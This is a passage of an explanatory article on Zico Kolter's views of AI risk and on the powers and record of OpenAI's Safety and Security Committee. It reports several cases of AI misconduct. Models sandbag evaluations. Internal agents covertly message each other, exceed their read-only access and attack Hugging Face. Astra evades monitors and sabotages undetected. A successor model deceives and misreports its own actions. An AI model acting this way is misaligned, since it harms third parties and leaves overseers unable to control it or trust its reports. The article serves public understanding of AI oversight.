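Kolter said he didn't know and couldn't call this outcome unlikely. One of his two suggestions was to look for technical or policy measures to slow any takeoff, a period in which AI abilities grow extremely fast. This answers part of Shlegeris's worry, because extra time is useful even if nobody can tell which research will work. But Kolter didn't say what the measures would be, and a government or company would still have to adopt them on inconclusive evidence.

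He also suggested that people in the field should be ready to change their minds. He was most concerned that experts would commit to one view of the world and keep believing it after any outsider could see that it was wrong. He gave the example of people at AI conferences who still called language models a fad.

### Does general intelligence need full autonomy?

At the same event, the physicist Max Tegmark had described artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system with extreme intelligence, generality and autonomy. Kolter objected that this makes AGI bad by definition. He would define it by intelligence and generality alone, so developers could build it and still restrict what it may do. He said that very few AI labs were trying to give their systems full autonomy, and that none offered customers an agent that could run any command on an unsecured server, let alone on one holding the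 agent's own code.

Shlegeris doubted that this restraint would last. He had built an agent that ran each command only after he pressed a key, and the obvious next step was to remove the key press. Checking everything an AI does is unpleasant, and so is giving it no more access than you would give a contractor you don't much trust. People who want a lot of work out of their agents will keep loosening the limits.

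Kolter replied that an agent without the key press still isn't fully autonomous. Shlegeris's agent ran on Claude without access to Claude's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and Kolter pointed out that this had hardly limited its usefulness. So he drew the line at running an agent on a machine that holds the agent's own weights and code. When Shlegeris asked how likely it was that OpenAI was already doing this, Kolter began to say that he probably couldn't answer, then said that, as far as he knew, no such system existed.

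Kolter's line makes sense as protection against an agent that copies or rewrites itself, but it does much less to stop one that gets into other people's computers over an ordinary internet connection without copying or changing its own weights.

### Theft and copying

Shlegeris also asked about security. Some people at AI companies expected superintelligence within about three years, while some computer security experts thought adequate protection for model weights would take five. He found it hard to put the chance that security would be "wildly inadequate" below 50%.

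Kolter doubted the fastest forecasts of AI progress. He thought level 3 security, on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, would be acceptable for the AGI most people were talking about, which could replace some human labour. In his view, the main risk at that stage would be losing ground to competitors. He thought it was possible to build sufficient security for the AI of three years later, but only with a lot of work.

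The RAND study is about stopping people from stealing a model's weights, but Kolter added that a competitor can copy much of a model's ability without them, by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. A company can't completely block this technique, called distillation, because it has to let customers use the model. Kolter thought a developer might reach the highest security level and still see someone release an open version of its model about a year later. Anyone could then run that version without the original company's safeguards. He hoped that "sane people" would not release a model capable of taking over the world. He said he had some faith in humanity, but less in the way people and companies act together.

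### Harm without an attacker

In autumn 2025, Kolter listed four dangers in a two-part podcast from his university, Carnegie Mellon. According to the university, he kept the original three and added the effects of AI on jobs, the economy and mental health. The second part, Carnegie Mellon University's *Guiding a Safe Future for AI* (2025), also covered deepfakes, bias and how relationships with chatbots affect vulnerable people psychologically. In an Associated Press interview that Fortune (2025) carried in November, Kolter said his committee was "not just talking about existential concerns".

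The new category covers harms that can occur when everyone involved is acting as intended and the model is working well, such as losing a job to AI or growing unhealthily attached to a chatbot. In the February scheme, an outsider, the user or the AI always misbehaves. Red teaming is a poor way to find the new harms because there is no attack to look for. A company would have to study what happens to its users over time.

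It's hard to tell whether Kolter had changed his mind or was just speaking to a different audience. The people at the February event worked on AI safety and asked mostly about loss of control, while the podcast was for the general public. The university summarised his outlook for the next five years as "optimistic yet cautious". It also reported that he thinks AI needs joint oversight by industry, universities and government because it automates intelligence, whereas earlier technologies automated physical labour or calculation.

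### Many users, few models

By June 2026, when he spoke to Latent Space, Kolter was also stressing the danger of correlated failure. Many companies run their agents on the same few models, so an attacker who finds a weakness in a popular coding agent such as Codex or Claude Code can use it against all of them.

Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of a serious breach in a given year. If their systems are unrelated, about ten will have one, and the number will almost never exceed 25. If they all depend on one model with one possible flaw, there is a 99% chance that none is hit and a 1% chance that all 1,000 are. The average is ten in both cases, but the second is much more dangerous for society, and years without a breach are weak evidence of safety in that case. Kolter said a major breach "will happen" and described it as an event that everyone can see coming.

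He also said that models under test sometimes reason that they should not score too well, because their developer might then decide not to release them. As a result, a test can understate a model's abilities. Kolter's remedy, which comes from his own field, is for testers to attack the model, as they would to get past a refusal, until it shows its full ability.

Developers notice such reasoning by reading the chain of thought, the text a model writes while it works through a problem. Kolter thought models had a strong tendency to keep reasoning in ordinary language, though he allowed that this wasn't fully resilient. Later evidence from OpenAI is less reassuring. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three dismissed safety researchers, mention in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to Kolter's committee and two other bodies, that one of them had investigated why the chain of thought of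 Astra-class models had become harder for people to monitor.

### New hope for interpretability

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model and why. Kolter told Latent Space that it still lagged far behind the growth in what models can do, but that he had become more optimistic about it. Unlike neuroscientists, interpretability researchers can observe every part of a network, return it to an earlier state and see what would have happened if one thing had been different. Yet they understand little, which Kolter thought was because they had tested small hypotheses one at a time and lacked the people and patience for more. He didn't think the field was really a science yet.

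Coding agents could change this by running a huge number of experiments. Kolter said that if AI is going to automate science, it should perhaps start with the study of AI itself. Better knowledge of which internal patterns produce which behaviour would let developers suppress the harmful ones. His own attempt at this, circuit breakers, stopped many known attacks but not later ones.

### The test of July 2026

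In February 2025, Kolter was more worried about very capable AI systems that anyone could use or misuse than about systems that companies use only internally, which might have more autonomy. This judgement has aged badly. His questioner was more worried about the internal systems. Kolter agreed that they might one day become society's biggest concern, but he didn't expect this "in the super near future".

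Seventeen months later, agents that OpenAI was running internally broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had also passed messages to each other between May and July through at least 18 previously undisclosed websites. The researchers who first noticed the activity think that OpenAI had probably allowed the agents only to read web pages, but that the agents found old wikis and other sites where an unusual command let them write as well (鲍, *OpenAI"失控"智能体活动范围远超此前披露*, a Chinese account of the Reuters report).

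These events count against Kolter's view of the near future. They also count against the comfort he took from limits on autonomy, since the agents got round their limits without needing their own weights. The expected order of dangers looks less tidy too, because prompt injection was still unsolved when agents began acting against their developer's wishes. But the events don't show that internal systems are now the chief danger, which was the question Kolter had answered. As far as anyone has reported, they also fall short of full loss of control, because OpenAI could still stop its agents.

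TechCrunch reported on 9 September 2026 that Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents. A Ukrainian version of the report, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), adds that OpenAI did not respond when TechCrunch asked for Kolter's opinion of the company's approach to safety after the incidents. A board member may have legal reasons to keep quiet during an investigation, but his silence meant that the public could not tell whether the incidents had changed his ranking of the risks.

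### Christiano's more urgent view

Paul Christiano, who joined Kolter's committee in September 2026, has been much more outspoken. He helped develop the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he called the risk of losing control of AI "now acute" and said the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level.

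His first reason is that AI may soon do AI research without human help. OpenAI has predicted it could have the necessary capabilities within 18 months, while Christiano thinks it could take from several months to several years. Each improvement would produce more and better automated researchers, who would make further improvements. Computing power might run short and new ideas might get harder to find, but he thinks the feedback could be strong enough to overcome both. Six months of it could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He believes the result would be superintelligence.

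His second reason is that developers train agents to maximize the reward they get for success. An agent trained this way might learn to seek power, undermine human control and hide what it has done, if that brings more reward. Researchers have long considered this possible in theory, and Christiano thinks the recent incidents show that it is more than a theory.

Kolter had named recursive self-improvement as part of his third danger, but he gave no date for it and was sceptical of the most dramatic forecasts. His statement and Christiano's are nineteen months apart, so events in between may explain some of the difference. Christiano bases his view on the recent growth in AI abilities. Christiano also wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously other members of the committee took these issues, but this is weak evidence about Kolter, since a new member is unlikely to criticise his colleagues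 in public.

Kolter and Christiano seem to see automated research differently. Kolter's hope for interpretability depends on agents that can run experiments on AI models by themselves. Agents with that skill could also help build stronger models, which worries Christiano. The two views are compatible if understanding of AI models advances faster than the models' abilities, but by Kolter's account, understanding was far behind in 2026.

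Christiano estimates the risk at 4% over one year and 15% over three. If the first year passes safely, this leaves a risk of about 11% over the next two, or roughly 6% a year. Wilkins (2026) reported in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year* that in November he gave a figure of "maybe 20 percent" within a year. That figure covers any way misaligned AI might stop people from living normally, including collateral damage, so it can't be compared directly with the 4% he gave two months earlier.

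Kolter's complaint about "vibes" was about how far research reduces the risk, but it would also apply to these numbers. Christiano largely accepts the point, saying the numbers express his personal beliefs and don't come from a model that gives precise or stable results.

Kolter and Christiano are closer on slowing down. Christiano wants developers to slow their work when safety requires it and governments to coordinate at home and abroad. In 2025, Kolter had already said that a slower takeoff was worth investigating. Three days after Christiano's statement, Huo (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly called for a slowdown.

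## What power does Kolter's committee have over OpenAI, and how has it been used?

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on 28 May 2024, soon after the company began training a new frontier model. OpenAI (2024) named four directors to lead it: Bret Taylor, the board's chair; Adam D'Angelo, who runs Quora; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Sam Altman, who as chief executive was responsible for the work under review. Five senior employees also joined. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safeguards and could only make recommendations to the full board.

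On 16 September 2024 OpenAI announced that the SSC would become an independent oversight committee with Kolter as chair. Altman and Taylor were no longer on it. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general who had joined in June. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the company's leaders would brief the committee on the safety tests for each major model. The committee could, "along with the full board", delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with its concerns. The committee was independent of management, but all four members were OpenAI directors.

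### What the committee may order

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as OpenAI Group PBC, a for-profit company controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan for about a year and agreed not to object in return for commitments, several of which concern the SSC.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the committee oversight of safety and security in the development and release of models. The committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and it can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The Foundation and the company must also sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. Kolter told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, that the agreements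 largely confirmed powers the committee already had. But the agreements make those powers harder to remove, because OpenAI must warn the California attorney general before materially changing them.

The committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board and may not sit on the company's. Neither agreement gives a reason for this rule, but according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), one of the attorney general's aims was to keep the company's financial interests from diluting the safety mission. Kolter has duties only to the Foundation, so he doesn't have to weigh its mission against the interests of the company's shareholders. He may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees as a non-voting observer.

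The rule applies only to the chair. D'Angelo, Seligman and Nakasone sat on both boards, so three of the four members also had duties to the company. The company's directors may consider only the mission when they deal with safety and security, so in theory the overlap shouldn't matter. But this depends on which questions count as safety questions, and OpenAI has not explained publicly how it decides that. It also has not published the contract that contains the approval right.

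Kolter's access to information may also have a gap. The California agreement entitles him to whatever the company's board receives about safety, but that doesn't help him if managers don't tell the board about a problem.

### How a release reaches the committee

OpenAI's staff review a model before the committee does. The April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as the ability to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as the ability to create new ones. A model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development.

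The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, examines the safeguards and can recommend release, more testing or stronger protections. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the SSC oversees that decision. So management has normally decided that a model is safe enough before the committee considers its release, and most of the evidence probably comes from management's staff.

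That staff changed in 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reported that the company had broken up its preparedness team and that its head of safety had left in July. OpenAI disputes that it broke up the team.

The framework covers models that OpenAI uses internally, but it is company policy. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. California can fine OpenAI up to $1 million for each violation of the second document. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by critics of the restructuring, objected that this document is weaker than the first and largely covers models released to outsiders. If the critics are right, the committee is one of the few checks on how OpenAI handles its internal models.

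### Two formal requests for delay

In November 2025 Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential. In May 2026 he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. According to the transcript as quoted by Not For Private Gain, he said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said its requests for more information before the final review had also held up releases many other times, and that the company had never pushed back.

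The testimony shows that the committee has used its power, but doesn't specify which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what OpenAI changed as a result. The lack of pushback may mean that the company takes the committee seriously, or that the committee has never asked for anything very burdensome.

### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious known challenge to the arrangement came during internal testing, before OpenAI was considering a release. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's agents began using an improvised message board on 12 May 2026, although OpenAI was supposed to keep them apart. On 27 June the company's responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later.

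About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on its servers, stole internal credentials and copied private code. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that OpenAI could fully test their cyber abilities, and that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. The company's monitoring was not running on these tests. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's explanation that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

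OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to strengthen isolation, monitoring and alignment training, and held back its largest training run until 28 August. The new monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed for parts of training, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but on the same day OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* named the incident as one of two developments that showed the growing risks.

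The committee's only publicly known role in the incident is overseeing the investigation, which an OpenAI spokesperson mentioned in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026). It isn't known whether Kolter or his colleagues heard about the message board or the server crash before the attack, or whether they asked for the pause in training. If they knew, they could have required stronger safeguards, since their authority covers development. If they didn't, their power to halt a release couldn't have helped, because OpenAI wasn't releasing anything.

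One expert told Fortune that, on a plain reading, the models had already passed the Critical threshold. The threshold's wording is open to dispute because it refers to finding flaws "of all severity levels". But if he was right, OpenAI's rules required much stronger safeguards during the models' development.

### Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a different model, had Critical cyber capability. It slowed Astra's development and told the White House that the release would be late, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating, which it had never given a model before. In expert tests, Astra had built an attack that broke out of a web browser and ran commands on the host computer. It had also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to gain full control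 from an ordinary user account.

OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, with its most advanced cyber abilities limited at first to a small group of testers. It judged the safeguards sufficient, partly because of a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its normal safeguards, tried to attack surrounding systems in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. But Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI reported that when testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected. Those skills make its good behaviour in a test less reassuring, although OpenAI found them mostly by instructing Astra to use them.

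According to CNMO科技's Chinese news report *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), Kolter's committee makes the final decision on new releases, including Astra. The committee presumably reviewed Astra and approved it. OpenAI didn't mention the committee in its announcements of 1 and 3 September, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee asked for any of the delay or set conditions.

Not For Private Gain makes the more basic objection that the Preparedness Framework contained no specific safeguards for Critical models. OpenAI had intended to add them before any model reached that level, and it was still rewriting the framework in August. The committee therefore had no published standard to hold Astra to and had to judge safeguards that OpenAI was still designing.

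### Christiano and the model OpenAI withheld

On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano was joining its board and the SSC. Like Kolter, he is a non-voting observer on the company's board. Delaware had required that by late October a second director serve only on the Foundation's board, and Christiano's appointment met that condition about seven weeks early. California's version of the condition refers to a "current" director, which might mean someone already on the board in 2025.

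Christiano wrote that joining did not mean he endorsed OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results". So far, outsiders can verify very little of the committee's own work.

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Kobie (2026) adds in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that the model was more deceptive than earlier versions and didn't tell people what it had or hadn't done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its task and keeping it from giving up too easily.

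This is the clearest public case of OpenAI giving up a release for safety, and it came less than three weeks after Christiano's appointment. OpenAI presented the decision as its own rather than the committee's. Staff may have rejected the model before the committee had to, and if so, the case would be better evidence of how the staff review works than of Kolter's oversight.

### The dismissals and the outside evaluators

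In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press (October 2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported that the company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information. OpenAI denied firing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out.

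In their letter to the SSC, all three denied leaking information about Astra's design to the press. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluation organisation, during the Hugging Face investigation. He said he had tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing at the time. Balesni said he had told board members and senior executives about his work with other companies, and had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang said she had accidentally opened a sensitive email through access that OpenAI had given her for recruiting, and had reported it within minutes.

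Outsiders can't decide between these accounts without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation. In 2024 OpenAI had said that the SSC would benefit from regular contact with its safety teams, but Korbak and colleagues warned that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. Whichever account is right, the committee has good reason to find out whether employees are afraid, because it works part-time and depends on them to report problems. It is not publicly known whether Kolter's committee approved the dismissals, looked into them or answered the letter.

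The researchers also asked OpenAI to keep Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Later in October, METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* reported gaps in how OpenAI had been monitoring its internal agents.

OpenAI began a pilot programme with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. Huo (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that the pilot looked much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. But even limited access could help the committee if the evaluators' findings reach it without going through management first.

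### Can outsiders judge the committee?

One reason to treat the committee as a real check is its legal powers. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told KPBS (2025) that the agreements envisioned a "pretty active role" for it, and Kolter's testimony suggests that it has played one at least sometimes. A committee can also be effective even if it rarely intervenes formally, because staff who expect hard questions may fix problems before the review.

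A weak committee might leave much the same public record. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy group Encode, told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic", especially if Kolter's group could hire staff. Ten months later he co-signed the Not For Private Gain review, which found no public evidence that the Foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation's known hires worked mainly on grants and general operations. Taylor had testified that the Foundation had no staff for safety research and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That description is odd, given that the Foundation can overrule the company on safety, but he was answering a question about research, so it doesn't prove that the committee lacks support.

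The California agreement obliges OpenAI Group to provide the people and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides if they disagree. The company's reluctance to pay would therefore not justify a shortage of committee staff. But in early September 2026 nine of the Foundation's ten directors also sat on the company's board, so most of the people entitled to demand more staff would also be responsible for supplying them.

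Calvin and his co-signatories are campaigners, but their findings are fairly measured. Because of Kolter's testimony, they rated OpenAI compliant on the committee's power to halt releases, and they rated it only "potentially noncompliant" on the committee's resources. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full account of why the committee delayed a model could reveal dangerous weaknesses. OpenAI could publish the number and length of delays, the size of the committee's staff and the text of the approval contract without that risk. The company must publish a report on its mission every year, and the critics asked it to include such details in the first one.

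### Gray Swan and conflicts of interest

Kolter co-founded Gray Swan, which sells testing to AI labs, and he chairs the committee that judges OpenAI's models. If OpenAI buys from Gray Swan, he might be reluctant to upset a customer, or might have to assess evidence that his own company produced. If OpenAI's competitors buy from Gray Swan, he has confidential knowledge of OpenAI while advising a company that supplies its competitors. He could also be biased towards caution, because stricter testing requirements would create more business for companies like Gray Swan.

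None of this shows that Kolter has acted improperly, and the same experience makes him unusually well qualified to question OpenAI's tests. Calvin thought Kolter had the right background for the job. Not For Private Gain lists six of the Foundation's ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, including D'Angelo, whose company is a major OpenAI customer. Kolter is not on the list, although his company, which tests models for AI labs, seems to belong to that market.

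The agreements require most of the company's directors to be independent, but Kolter is not a company director, so this requirement doesn't apply to him. They also require conflict-of-interest policies across OpenAI, but the company has not disclosed their details. There is no known public statement that Kolter steps aside from any decision because of Gray Swan, though he may have a private arrangement. By contrast, when Christiano joined, the Foundation announced that he would recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations in his government job.

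A similar recusal would be awkward for Kolter because reviewing test results before major releases is central to the committee's work. If Gray Swan tested the models being released, he might have to miss the decisions where his expertise is most useful. It would be simpler for Gray Swan not to sell testing to OpenAI while he is chair, or for OpenAI to disclose any contracts and let another member lead the discussion of Gray Swan's results.
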